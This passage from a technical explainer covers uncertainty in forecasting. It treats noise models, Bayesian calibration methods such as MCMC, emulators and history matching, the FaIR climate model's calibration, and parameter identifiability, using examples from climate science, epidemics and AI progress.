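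Assuming independent noise when the truth is a random walk greatly understates the uncertainty in the slope, and the mistake is hard to detect from the fit. Over a short period, a straight line follows a random walk fairly closely because its slope adjusts to wherever the walk went. In the invented record, deviations around the line would typically be only about 0.3 doublings. The ordinary formula would give the slope a standard error of about 0.04, when the true value is about 0.23. A 90 percent range calculated this way would contain the true growth rate less than a quarter of the time.

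It is hard to tell from the record which noise model is right. When a line is fitted to 24 observations, the residuals have an estimated autocorrelation of about 0.5 on average if the noise is AR(1) with ρ = 0.7, and about 0.6 if it is a random walk. Single estimates vary by much more than that difference, so the forecaster has to consider the mechanism behind the noise. The effect of a delayed product launch wears off when the product appears, which suggests AR(1), while a discovery with a lasting effect suggests a random walk. A forecaster who finds both plausible can give each noise model a prior probability and average the forecasts using those probabilities as weights.

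Some analysts try to avoid choosing a formula for the noise by using nonparametric methods, which resample the record instead. Poppick and colleagues argue that these methods need long records and can badly understate uncertainty when the record is short and strongly autocorrelated. They found that even a somewhat wrong noise formula could give more accurate uncertainty estimates if it captured the slow fluctuations.

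### Where the size of the variability comes from

The figure of 0.5 doublings was an assumption. With a real record, the most obvious way to estimate it is from the residuals, the deviations that remain after fitting the forced response. But residuals depend on what the forecaster fitted. Poppick and colleagues point out that when a straight line is fitted to temperature over a short period, slow natural swings are hard to tell from the trend. Forced warming is not straight over a long period, so part of it ends up in the residuals and makes natural variability look larger than it is. A more flexible curve doesn't help, because it can follow slow natural swings as easily as forced change.

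Their remedy is to relate temperature to its causes instead of to the date. A forecasting model driven by greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions can apply to the whole record, and further observations keep adding information about its parameters. Similarly, relating the time horizon to effective compute accounts for years when companies expanded their training runs unusually fast, whereas a line fitted to dates would treat those years as noise.

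Climate scientists can also estimate unforced variability from control simulations, in which a detailed climate model runs for centuries with constant outside influences, so any variation is unforced. Albright and colleagues used the last 400 years of 39 such simulations. The variance of global yearly temperature averaged 0.019 °C² (a standard deviation of about 0.14 °C), and the autocorrelation from one year to the next averaged 0.57. The variance varied considerably between simulations, with a standard deviation of 0.011 °C².

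*Underestimating Internal Variability Leads to Narrow Estimates of Climate System Properties* estimated the same climate properties using the internal variability from each of 25 climate models in turn. The estimates differed greatly depending on which model's variability was used. Pooling variability from several models gave wider distributions, and the paper concludes that relying on a single model understates the uncertainty.

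Slow fluctuations are the hardest to measure and affect the estimate most. When Albright and colleagues averaged their control simulations over ten-year blocks, the persistence from one decade to the next implied a yearly autocorrelation of 0.90. They repeated their estimate with this value and twice the variance of the shocks, which together made the noise variance five times as large. The strongest aerosol cooling they considered plausible (the 5th percentile for 2010–2019) went from −1.3 to −1.6 watts per square metre. Adding slow measurement errors of similar size moved it to −1.8. Much of the disagreement among earlier studies about this limit seems to come from their noise assumptions.

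Forecasters of AI progress have no control simulations, because nobody can rerun the years since 2019 with investment held constant. Repeated training runs would show how much luck affects a single AI system, but not how much it affects the timing of discoveries across the field. The scatter among AI systems released on the same date is easy to measure, but it reflects lasting differences between developers as well as luck.

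The remaining option is joint estimation, which treats σ and ρ as additional unknown parameters with their own priors. The posterior then averages over the noise properties that fit the record instead of relying on one guess. *A climate sensitivity estimate using Bayesian fusion of instrumental observations and an Earth System model* (Olson, Sriver and colleagues, 2012) uses this method and obtains a climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 95 percent range of 1.8 to 4.9 °C. *The aerosol pathway is crucial for observationally constraining climate sensitivity* (Skeie, Aldrin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the size of the measurement errors in the same way, because the published error estimates may be too small or too large.

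Joint estimation can't extract information that the record lacks. Albright and colleagues fixed the variance but estimated ρ, starting from a flat prior between 0 and 1, and got 0.70 with a 90 percent range of 0.59 to 0.77. That range excludes the 0.90 implied by the ten-year averages. They suspect it is so narrow because an AR(1) process can't represent fluctuations over several decades. AI forecasters have less than a decade of data on time horizons, so they need an informative prior on slow fluctuations.

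### An experiment with simulated climates

Unforced variability in a single historical record can cause a large error in estimated climate sensitivity. Olson, Sriver and colleagues (2013), in *What is the effect of unresolved internal climate variability on climate sensitivity*, measured this error using simulated records. They chose a true climate sensitivity, calculated the forced response, added random noise, and then estimated the sensitivity as they would from a real record. Unforced variability alone caused the best estimate to miss the true value by 0.84 °C on average, and the largest errors were several degrees.

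A November 2012 draft by Olson and colleagues describes the design in detail, though its numbers differ somewhat (the average miss is 1.1 °C). They ran a climate model 250 times with different parameter values, then used a fast statistical approximation of it to produce temperatures for 1850–2006 and ocean heat for 1950–2003. The true sensitivity was 3.1 °C in most experiments. For each experiment, they generated 60 records with different AR(1) noise and calculated a full posterior from each.

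| Experiment in the draft | Standard deviation of the best estimates | Average width of the 68% range |
|---|---|---|
| All noise, flat priors | 1.6 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Unforced variability only, flat priors | 1.4 °C | 3.0 °C |
| All noise, true sensitivity of 4.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 4.5 °C |
| All noise, informative priors | 0.41 °C | 1.5 °C |

Removing every source of noise except unforced variability barely improved the estimates of climate sensitivity. In one record with only this variability, the best estimate was 7.5 °C, more than twice the true value. Olson and colleagues conclude that climate sensitivity would remain very uncertain even with perfect instruments and a perfect climate model. They point out that estimates based on the observed warming all share the same history, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

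Part of this result comes from the noise used in the experiment. The unforced variability came from three climate models, and its temperature component was slightly larger than all the temperature noise in the main experiment, which was estimated from real residuals. Removing the other sources of noise therefore reduced only the ocean-heat noise. If the three climate models vary too much from year to year, the experiment overstates the role of unforced variability. But the draft notes that climate models may underestimate the ocean's slow swings, which would have the opposite effect. With a record this noisy, informative priors cut the average width of the range by more than half, as the last row of the table shows.

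### Process noise and measurement error

So far the noise has lumped real fluctuation and measurement error together. A state-space model separates them by giving the true, unobserved value an equation of its own:

true horizon = last quarter's true horizon + growth + process noise

measured horizon = true horizon + measurement error

Process noise is unforced variability that enters the process and affects everything afterwards, whereas measurement error affects only one observation. David Roodman's stochastic model of economic history includes process noise, so shocks feed into later growth.

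Comparing changes over different intervals helps to estimate process noise and measurement error separately, because only process noise accumulates over time, although the estimates from a short record are imprecise. Suppose the process noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings a quarter (the random walk used above) and the measurement error has one of 0.3 doublings. The measured change then varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings over a quarter and 0.66 over a year. The two figures would be equal if there were only measurement error, and the yearly figure would be twice the quarterly one if there were only process noise.

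The separation determines how much a forecaster should revise an estimate after a surprise. Suppose a new measurement lies one doubling above the prediction. The estimate of the true horizon should rise by the full doubling if all the variability is process noise, but barely change if it is all measurement error and the record is long. With the values above and a known growth rate, the adjustment settles at 0.56 doublings and raises every later forecast by the same amount. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for linear state-space models with normally distributed noise, calculates this adjustment at each step, along with the likelihood.

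Skeie and colleagues use the same structure for the climate. A process model describes the Earth's energy balance, a data model relates temperature and ocean measurements to it, and a parameter model contains the priors.

During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, many forecasters did not separate unforced variability from the trend. To estimate *R*₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, they fitted a deterministic model, which has no process noise, to the cumulative number of cases. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) used a stochastic model, in which infection involves chance, to simulate 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement error. They then fitted the deterministic version to the weekly counts and to the cumulative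 counts.

The estimates of *R*₀ were about right on average with both kinds of data. With cumulative counts, however, the 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25 percent of the time. Each cumulative total includes the errors from all previous weeks, so independent weekly errors become a random walk, but the fitting method still treats them as independent. The cumulative curve is also smooth, which made the measurement error look far smaller than it was.

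A series that tracks the best AI result to date has a similar problem. One lucky measurement remains the best result until a better system appears, so the same error can affect several successive observations.

King and colleagues also fitted a stochastic model to the real weekly reports from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. For Sierra Leone, its forecast was much more uncertain than the deterministic one based on cumulative counts, and its uncertainty grew over time as new chance events accumulated, which the deterministic forecast's did not. In Guinea and Liberia, the real counts were smoother from week to week than nearly all of the stochastic model's 500 simulations, which suggested that the model was wrong about how the disease spread. One likely reason is that it assumed a uniformly mixed population, whereas the outbreak moved between local hotspots.

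### Is the variability really unforced?

A historical record does not show which fluctuations are unforced. A fluctuation may be called unforced only because the forecasting model leaves out its cause. Studies have classified volcanic eruptions both ways. Santer and colleagues treated the eruptions of El Chichón and Pinatubo as noise when they estimated temperature trends in the lower stratosphere, the layer above most weather. Leaving out the 12 seasons most affected changed the cooling in the newest satellite data from 0.19 to 0.37 °C per decade. Albright and colleagues instead made eruptions an input with a known history, so the cooling they cause is part of the forced response.

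The objection is correct, but the noise model can still be useful. A coin toss has physical causes too, and one half is still the right probability for someone who can't measure them. Similarly, a noise model can describe omitted causes if they are unrelated to the modelled inputs and will keep behaving as they did in the past.

If an omitted cause grew together with an input, the input's estimated effect will include the effect of the omitted cause. Suppose AI developers spent steadily more on training data while expanding training compute, but the forecaster included only compute. The estimated return to compute would be too high, and the residuals would not reveal the error. If better data had contributed 0.5 of the two doublings a year and then stopped improving, a four-year forecast would be two doublings too high. This is structural error, and a wider noise term doesn't correct the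 bias.

Moving a cause from the noise into the forecasting model helps explain the past, but it helps a forecast only if the cause is predictable. The dates of past volcanic eruptions sharpen the estimate of climate sensitivity. Future eruptions remain random, so they belong in the forecast's noise. Similarly, a forecaster can use the partly known history of AI investment to explain past progress, but still has to allow for booms and cuts that nobody can foresee.

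## Computing the joint distribution

To compute the posterior, the forecaster has to multiply the prior by the likelihood for every combination of parameter values that matters. Algebra gives the exact posterior for a few simple forecasting models. For the others, the forecaster runs the model many times with different parameter values. Methods for doing this differ in how they choose those values, how many runs they need, and whether they produce probabilities.

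### Two parameters, worked by hand

Suppose the time horizon grows by *s* doublings a year (*s* now stands for the growth of the horizon itself, not of efficiency), and

*s* = *a* × *g* + *b*

*g* is the yearly growth of training compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each order of magnitude adds *a* doublings, and *b* is the growth that would happen without extra compute. In the past, *g* was 0.6, or about fourfold growth a year. The priors are independent normal distributions, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for *a*, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for *b*. The historical record gives *s* = 2.0 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly larger than the standard error for the invented record with AR(1) noise.

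Before seeing the record, the forecaster expects growth of 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, with a variance of 0.6² × 1² + 0.5² = 0.61. Adding the variance of the observation, 0.15², gives 0.6325. The observed growth is 0.2 below the expected value. Because the equation is linear and all the distributions are normal, each parameter's mean moves by this surprise times the parameter's covariance with *s*, divided by 0.6325. The covariances are 0.6 × 1² = 0.6 for *a* and 0.5² = 0.25 for *b*:

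mean of *a* = 2 − 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.6325 = 1.81

mean of *b* = 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.6325 = 0.92

The same covariances give the posterior spread:

variance of *a* = 1 − 0.6² / 0.6325 = 0.431

variance of *b* = 0.25 − 0.25² / 0.6325 = 0.151

covariance = −0.6 × 0.25 / 0.6325 = −0.237

The standard deviations are therefore 0.66 and 0.39, not much smaller than before, but the correlation changes from 0 to −0.237/√(0.431 × 0.151) = −0.93. The record mostly rules out combinations in which both parameters are high or both are low.

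If compute growth now falls to 0.3, the forecast is 0.3 × 1.81 + 0.92 = 1.46 doublings a year. Its variance is 0.3² × 0.431 + 0.151 + 2 × 0.3 × (−0.237) = 0.048, so the standard deviation is 0.22. A reader who knows only the two separate posteriors and treats them as independent leaves out the last term and gets 0.44, twice the correct value. Even with an exact record of past growth, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.19, because we still wouldn't know how much of that growth came from compute.

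### Grids

A grid works for equations of any form. The forecaster picks evenly spaced values of each parameter and applies Bayes' rule to every combination, as in the earlier update with three growth rates. The table shows a few points from a grid for the same example, with the prior and likelihood each shown relative to its highest value.

| *a* | *b* | Predicted past growth | Relative prior | Relative likelihood | Product |
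|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.61 | below 0.000001 | about 0 |

The grid has to be fine enough to catch the narrow ridge of good combinations. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 runs, three need a million, and ten need 10²⁰. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) calibrates particle-physics simulations with around 20 parameters, and trying only the corners of that parameter space would take over half a million runs. Grids are therefore best for two or three parameters, where they are also the easiest method to check.

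### Weighting draws from the prior

With more parameters, the forecaster can draw combinations at random from the prior, run the forecasting model for each, and weight each run by its share of the total likelihood:

weight of run *i* = p(*y* | θᵢ) / sum of p(*y* | θⱼ) over all runs *j*

This method, a form of importance sampling, is simple, and the runs can proceed in parallel. When new data arrive, the forecaster can reweight the old runs if the model's output already covers the new period. The main diagnostic is the effective number of runs, which *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) approximates as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This number equals the total number of runs if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. In the worked example, 10,000 draws would give about 2,600 effective runs. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep each run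 with a probability equal to its relative likelihood, which would leave about 1,800 runs with equal weight.

The method fails when the record constrains many things at once. Suppose a forecasting model had ten separate pairs of parameters like *a* and *b*, each with its own observation. Each observation would cut the effective share of runs to about 26 percent, so all ten together would leave roughly one effective run per 800,000 draws. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) showed that this collapse is general. In its simulations, the largest weight still moved towards 1 when the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100 and the number of draws from 316 to 100,000. For normal distributions, the number of draws has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) found that the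 collapse depends on the effective dimension, so parameters that the data barely constrain contribute little to it.

Resampling can hide the fact that a few runs have almost all the weight. Forecasters often resample by drawing runs with replacement in proportion to their weights, so that every run in the new sample counts equally. The formula for the effective number of runs then gives the full sample size, even if the sample consists of many copies of the same three runs. The forecaster should calculate the effective number before resampling and count the distinct runs afterwards.

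The usual remedy is to sample from a distribution closer to the posterior than the prior is, and to multiply each weight by the ratio of the prior density to the sampling density. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reviews this and other remedies. It also covers particle filters, which apply the weighting at each time step and resample when the weights become too uneven. They suit nonlinear state-space models, for which the Kalman filter is not exact.

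### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a chain of parameter combinations that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, each step starts with a random proposal near the current combination. The algorithm divides the proposal's prior × likelihood by that of the current combination. If the ratio is above 1, the chain moves to the proposal. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, the current combination is counted again. The term p(*y*), which is hard to compute, cancels out of the ratio.

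In the grid table, a chain at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 would always accept a proposed move to the second row, because 0.44 is more than 0.41. It would accept a move to the third row 41 percent of the time and a move to the last row about once in a million times.

MCMC avoids wasting most of its runs on improbable combinations, so it is the standard choice for a fast forecasting model with more than a few parameters. However, its draws are not independent. A strong correlation like the −0.93 above forces a simple chain to take short steps along the ridge, so successive draws hardly differ. If their autocorrelation is 0.9 and decays as in an AR(1) process, 4,000 draws are only about as informative as 210 independent ones.

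The forecaster also has to check that the chain has converged, meaning that its draws no longer depend on where it started. The usual check runs several chains from different starting points and compares them:

R̂ = √(*V* / *W*)

*W* is the average variance within the chains, and *V* estimates the total variance, including the differences between the chains' means. If two of four chains settle one standard deviation above the other two, R̂ is about 1.13 when each chain is split in half, as is now standard. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend at least four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. The older threshold of 1.1 misses serious failures. In one of their tests, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, yet the traditional R̂ stayed well below 1.1. Their version, which uses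 the ranks of the draws and also compares the chains' spreads, detected the problem. They also recommend checking the tails separately, which matters here because a 90 percent range depends on them.

These checks cannot detect a region that none of the chains has visited. If all four chains started in one of the two clusters of climate feedbacks that Goodwin and Cael found, they could agree perfectly and still miss the other cluster.

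### Emulators and history matching

MCMC can be too slow to be practical for large simulations. One run of *June*, which simulates an epidemic in England person by person, takes about 10 hours on 64 processor cores. A chain of 10,000 runs would take more than 11 years.

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation to a slow model. A forecasting model with a handful of equations doesn't need one. To build an emulator, the forecaster runs the slow model at combinations spread across the parameter space, fits the emulator to the results, and tests it on other runs. The most common kind, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar parameter values give correlated outputs. Suppose the output at a new combination has a correlation of 0.8 with the output of an earlier run, which was 1 unit above average. The emulator then predicts 0.8 units above average for the new combination, with 1 − 0.8² =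 36 percent of the original variance. With many runs, the calculation uses the whole covariance matrix, and *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* notes that the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. The likelihood should include the emulator's error, or the posterior will be too narrow.

History matching asks less of the data. It only rules out parameter values that fit badly, using a measure called implausibility:

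*I*(θ)² = (observation − predicted output at θ)² / (sum of the error variances)

The variances in the denominator are for emulator error, structural error, unforced variability and measurement error. Iskauskas and colleagues rule out combinations with an implausibility above 3, because any single-peaked distribution has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. When there are several outputs, the forecaster can use the largest implausibility, as *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) suggests, so that a large miss on one output is enough to reject a combination.

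In the worked example, the combination *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 has an implausibility of 0.8/0.15 = 5.3 and is ruled out. The combination *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 has an implausibility of 2.7 and is kept, although its relative likelihood is only 0.03. A low implausibility can come from a large variance in the denominator as well as from a good fit. If the search covers two prior standard deviations on either side of each mean, the remaining combinations give growth between 0.8 and 2.2 when compute growth falls to 0.3. History matching does not show which values in that range are likely.

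The procedure works in waves. After each wave, the forecaster runs the slow model again within the remaining region, builds a better emulator there, and rules out more of it. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, applied nine waves to a simulation of HIV in Uganda with 22 parameters. In the region that remained, 65 percent of runs matched all 18 observed quantities. They suggest using history matching on its own or as preparation for a full Bayesian calibration.

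History matching can also reject every combination of parameter values, a sign that the model, the assumed errors or the emulator is wrong. *Feature calibration for computer models* (Xu, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) calls this the terminal case. MCMC would still return a posterior in this case.

### When the likelihood is missing

Some forecasting models are easy to simulate but have a likelihood that nobody can calculate, for example because many chance events interact. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood calculation with simulation. The forecaster draws parameters from the prior, simulates a complete history including its noise, and keeps the draw if chosen summaries of that history are close enough to the same summaries of the historical record.

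A smaller tolerance distorts the posterior less but keeps fewer draws. If the worked example accepted simulated growth within 0.3 of the observed 2.0, ABC would keep 29 percent of the draws, but the posterior would be about as wide as if the observation's standard error were 0.23 instead of 0.15. A tolerance of 0.03 would almost eliminate this distortion but would keep only 3 percent of the draws. Summaries that omit relevant information widen the posterior further.

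The hydrologists Keith Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a less formal method in 1992, called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). The forecaster chooses a score for goodness of fit, discards model runs that score below a threshold, and weights the rest by their scores. A common score is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observations.

Critics object that such a score is not a probability of the data, so the resulting ranges have no definite meaning and need not narrow as evidence accumulates. Suppose two parameter combinations have mean squared errors of 0.25 and 0.30, and the observations have a variance of 1. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.70, so GLUE gives the first 1.07 times the weight of the second, however long the record is. If the noise were independent and normal with variance 0.25, the first combination's likelihood would be 11 times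 the second's after 24 observations and almost 15,000 times after 96.

Defenders rightly reply that errors in real models are rarely independent, so formal likelihoods can be severely overconfident. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, the 24 observations would support odds of only about 1.5 to 1. But a better noise model solves that problem and keeps the connection to probability.

### The calibration of FaIR

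FaIR is a simple climate model that calculates global temperatures from emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used it to project warming under many emission scenarios. *fair-calibrate v1.4.1* (Smith, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) describes its calibration, which combines several of these methods.

The ensemble consisted of 1.6 million sampled combinations of 45 parameters. The priors came partly from fits to 49 complex climate models. They preserved correlations between parameters within each component, such as the carbon cycle, but treated different components as independent. Each run included simulated unforced variability.

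The first step rejected every run whose temperatures for 1850–2022 had a root-mean-square difference of more than 0.17 °C from the observations. This left 224,342 runs, or 14 percent. The second step reweighted these runs so that eight quantities matched target distributions from observations and IPCC assessments. Smith and colleagues then drew a final set of 841 from the reweighted runs, whose effective number was 4,356. They recommend keeping at least about 500 runs, with an effective number at least five times the size of the final set.

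The table shows the medians and 90 percent ranges. The last column gives the targets for a later version, 1.5.0, from *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C* (Gohar, Mathison and colleagues). The transient response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year.

| Quantity | Target, v1.4.1 | Result, v1.4.1 | Target, v1.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
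| Climate sensitivity, °C | 3.0 (2.0–5.0) | 2.96 (2.01–4.99) | 3.0 (2.0–5.0) |
| Transient response, °C | 1.8 (1.2–2.4) | 1.79 (1.31–2.38) | 1.8 (1.2–2.4) |
| Recent 20-year warming, °C | 1.03 (0.87–1.13) | 1.03 (0.86–1.13) | 1.09 (0.93–1.20) |
| Heat uptake since 1971, zettajoules | 465 (357–574) | 467 (356–587) | 465 (357–574) |
| Carbon dioxide, parts per million | 417.0 (416.2–417.8) | 417.0 (416.1–417.8) | 422.8 (422.4–423.2) |
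| All aerosol effects, W/m² | −1.3 (−2.0 to −0.6) | −1.27 (−1.94 to −0.56) | −1.3 (−2.0 to −0.6) |
| Aerosols' direct effect, W/m² | −0.3 (−0.6 to 0.0) | −0.30 (−0.58 to 0.00) | −0.3 (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| Aerosols' effect on clouds, W/m² | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | −0.96 (−1.66 to −0.35) | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) |

The low end of the transient response misses its target because none of the complex climate models behind the prior had a value that low. The prior therefore produces very few runs in that range, and reweighting can't add more.

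The temperature filter is the weakest step. Smith and colleagues call its limit somewhat arbitrary. They chose it to roughly reproduce the IPCC's uncertainty about present warming, and they warn that it may favour runs with little variability. A rough calculation supports this warning. If real and simulated temperatures both vary as much as in the average control simulation that Albright and colleagues analysed, even a run with a perfect forced response would typically miss by about 0.2 °C, because their fluctuations are unrelated. Later versions, including 1.6.0, have a slightly looser limit of 0.19 °C. Version 1.6.0, described in *fair calibration data*, still uses 1.6 million draws and keeps 841.

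The targets also overlap, because the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity already draws on historical warming, which is used again in the temperature filter and the target for recent warming. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes a smaller calibration of FaIR, with two uncertain parameters, that reduced the variance of projected mid-century warming by 42 to 54 percent. The paper says this reduction is probably modestly overstated because the calibration treated correlated constraints as independent.

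MCMC is an alternative for a model as fast as FaIR. *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a Bayesian calibration of an older version of FaIR with 20 parameters, using data up to 2005 and projecting forward from that year.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means setting one parameter so that the forecasting model exactly reproduces a chosen present-day value or growth rate. It takes one line of algebra and guarantees a correct starting point for the forecast, which helps explain its use in AI timelines models.

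In the worked example, a forecaster could draw *a* from its prior and set *b* = 2.0 − 0.6 × *a*, or draw *b* and solve for *a*. The table compares the means and standard deviations from these two methods with the Bayesian ones.

| Method | Growth at past compute growth (0.6) | Growth if compute growth falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 2.20 ± 0.78 | 1.60 ± 0.58 |
| Joint posterior | 2.01 ± 0.15 | 1.46 ± 0.22 |
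| Separate posteriors, treated as independent | 2.01 ± 0.55 | 1.46 ± 0.44 |
| Anchored by adjusting *b* | 2.00 ± 0 | 1.40 ± 0.30 |
| Anchored by adjusting *a* | 2.00 ± 0 | 1.50 ± 0.25 |

Anchoring treats the observed growth rate as exact, so it leaves no uncertainty if compute growth continues as before. If compute growth slows, anchoring gives too much uncertainty in this example because it ignores the prior on the adjusted parameter. A draw of *a* = 4 forces *b* to be −0.4, where the prior density of *b* is only 2 percent of its peak, but the draw still gets full weight. The forecast also depends on which parameter the forecaster adjusts, even though the priors and the observation are the same.

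Weighting each anchored draw by the prior density of the adjusted value fixes this second problem. Both versions then give 1.46 ± 0.19, the posterior for an exact observation. Accounting for observation error requires a likelihood.

An anchored parameter can also absorb errors from elsewhere in the model, as some do in the FaIR calibration. Reported emissions of several minor greenhouse gases were too low to explain their measured concentrations, so Smith and colleagues scaled the emissions to match the concentrations in 2019. The factor was 1.08 for nitrous oxide and 7.5 for nitrogen trifluoride. They could have lengthened the gases' atmospheric lifetimes instead, but they thought it plausible that countries had reported their emissions incompletely.

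For methane, they left the emissions unchanged and fitted the lifetime. The best-fitting lifetime for 1750 was 16.8 years with one set of historical emissions and 10.0 years with another. Later versions still use a single best-fitting methane lifetime, so the spread of the 841 runs does not include this uncertainty.

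## What a short record can and cannot settle

In the worked calibration, the record determined the sum 0.6 × *a* + *b* but not *a* and *b* separately. Whenever several causes grew together, the record determines only a combination of parameters, and the division among them depends on the prior.

Economists have this problem when they estimate how research effort turns into better technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare methods for estimating an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

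growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

*A* is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of software, and *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers. λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research input at a given moment. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and θ sets the scale.

If *A* and *I* both grow exponentially, at rates *g*_A and *g*_I, the left side is constant. The right side must then be constant too, so the growing input has to offset the growing difficulty exactly:

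λ × *g*_I = β × *g*_A, so λ/β = *g*_A/*g*_I

The ratio *r* = λ/β is the returns to research. If research input grows by 20 percent a year and technology by 30 percent, *r* is 1.5. Both λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6 fit this record. The two pairs give the same forecast as long as input keeps growing at the same rate. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would at first be twice as fast under the first pair and eight times as fast under the second.

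### More years or different variation

Statisticians call a parameter practically unidentifiable if the record is merely too short or too noisy to determine it, so that more years of similar data would settle its value. A structurally unidentifiable parameter would stay uncertain even with an endless, noise-free record, because different values of it give exactly the same predicted observations.

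In the worked calibration, the standard deviation of *a*, the effect of compute growth, was 0.66. A second record of the same length, with the same compute growth, would reduce it only to 0.65, and an infinitely long one to 0.64. A second record of the original length but without compute growth would reduce it to 0.33, because it would measure *b* directly. More years with the same compute growth would, however, settle the total growth rate.

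### How to detect the problem

The simplest check is to plot the posterior draws of two parameters against each other and look for a ridge. Erdil and colleagues found one using data on US productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation *c* of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, correlated inputs reduce the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately from *n* to *n* × (1 − *c*²), which here is a reduction from 67 yearly values to about 3.

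The best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. Erdil and colleagues also refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data. When they left out the few fits with a negative λ, the ratio *r* was 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.06.

A second check compares the posterior's width with the prior's. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation, the average rate at which efficiency improved between 2012 and 2022. They started from broad priors and got these 90 percent ranges:

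| Parameter | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.08–12.7 | 0.22–4.05 |
| λ | 0.08–12.7 | 0.29–6.02 |
| *r* = λ/β | 0.03–37.5 | 0.82–2.42 |

Before the update, the upper end of the range for *r* was 1,400 times the lower end. Afterwards, it was 3 times the lower end for *r* but still about 20 times for β and λ.

A narrower posterior doesn't prove that a parameter is identifiable. In the worked calibration with unlimited data, the standard deviation of *a* falls from 1 to 0.64 only because the prior on *b* rules out extreme combinations. Repeating the calibration with a different prior on *b* would reveal this dependence.

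A profile likelihood avoids priors. The forecaster fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the highest likelihood reached. For *a*, this plot is flat, because for any value of *a* some value of *b* matches the record exactly. For an identifiable parameter, the plot has a clear peak, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval contains the values whose likelihood is at least 15 percent of the maximum.

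Erdil and colleagues tested one point on this curve, λ = 0, where research input has no effect on progress. For US productivity, the test gave a p-value of 0.13, which corresponds to a likelihood of about 32 percent of the maximum. The data are therefore compatible with no effect. Erdil and colleagues think the effect may well exist, but these data alone are not enough reason to believe in it.

The same test gave a clearer result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish how many tests they run each day, and this input tracked progress much less closely than the number of researchers tracked US productivity. With 255 observations of the program's strength, λ was 0.39 and β was 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. The p-value for λ = 0 was 0.004, and the likelihood at λ = 0 was less than 2 percent of the maximum. Even this evidence could mislead, because developers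 may run more tests when progress looks promising.

### Three climate properties at once

Twentieth-century warming poses a similar problem. High climate sensitivity, weak cooling by aerosols and slow transport of heat into the deep ocean all increase surface warming, so many combinations match the observed amount. In *Quantifying uncertainties in climate system properties*, Forest, Stone and colleagues (2002) used three sets of observations to constrain all three properties together.

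Their preprint, *Quantifying Uncertainties in Climate System Properties using Recent Climate Observations* (2001), describes the method. They ran a simplified climate model for 1860–1995 with many combinations of the three properties and compared each run with the observations:

| Observations | Quantity compared | Combinations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | Averages for each decade from 1946 to 1995, in four bands of latitude | High sensitivity with slow ocean heat uptake |
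| Upper-air temperature | Change from 1961–80 to 1986–95, by latitude and height | High sensitivity with slow ocean heat uptake |
| Deep-ocean temperature | Trend from 1948 to 1995, down to 3,000 metres | High sensitivity with fast ocean heat uptake |

For each comparison, they calculated a misfit that gave less weight to the kinds of deviation that unforced variability often produces. They estimated this variability from control simulations with two complex climate models. They then calculated how easily unforced variability could explain the difference between each run's misfit and the smallest misfit, and used the result as a likelihood. They combined the three likelihoods with Bayes' rule.

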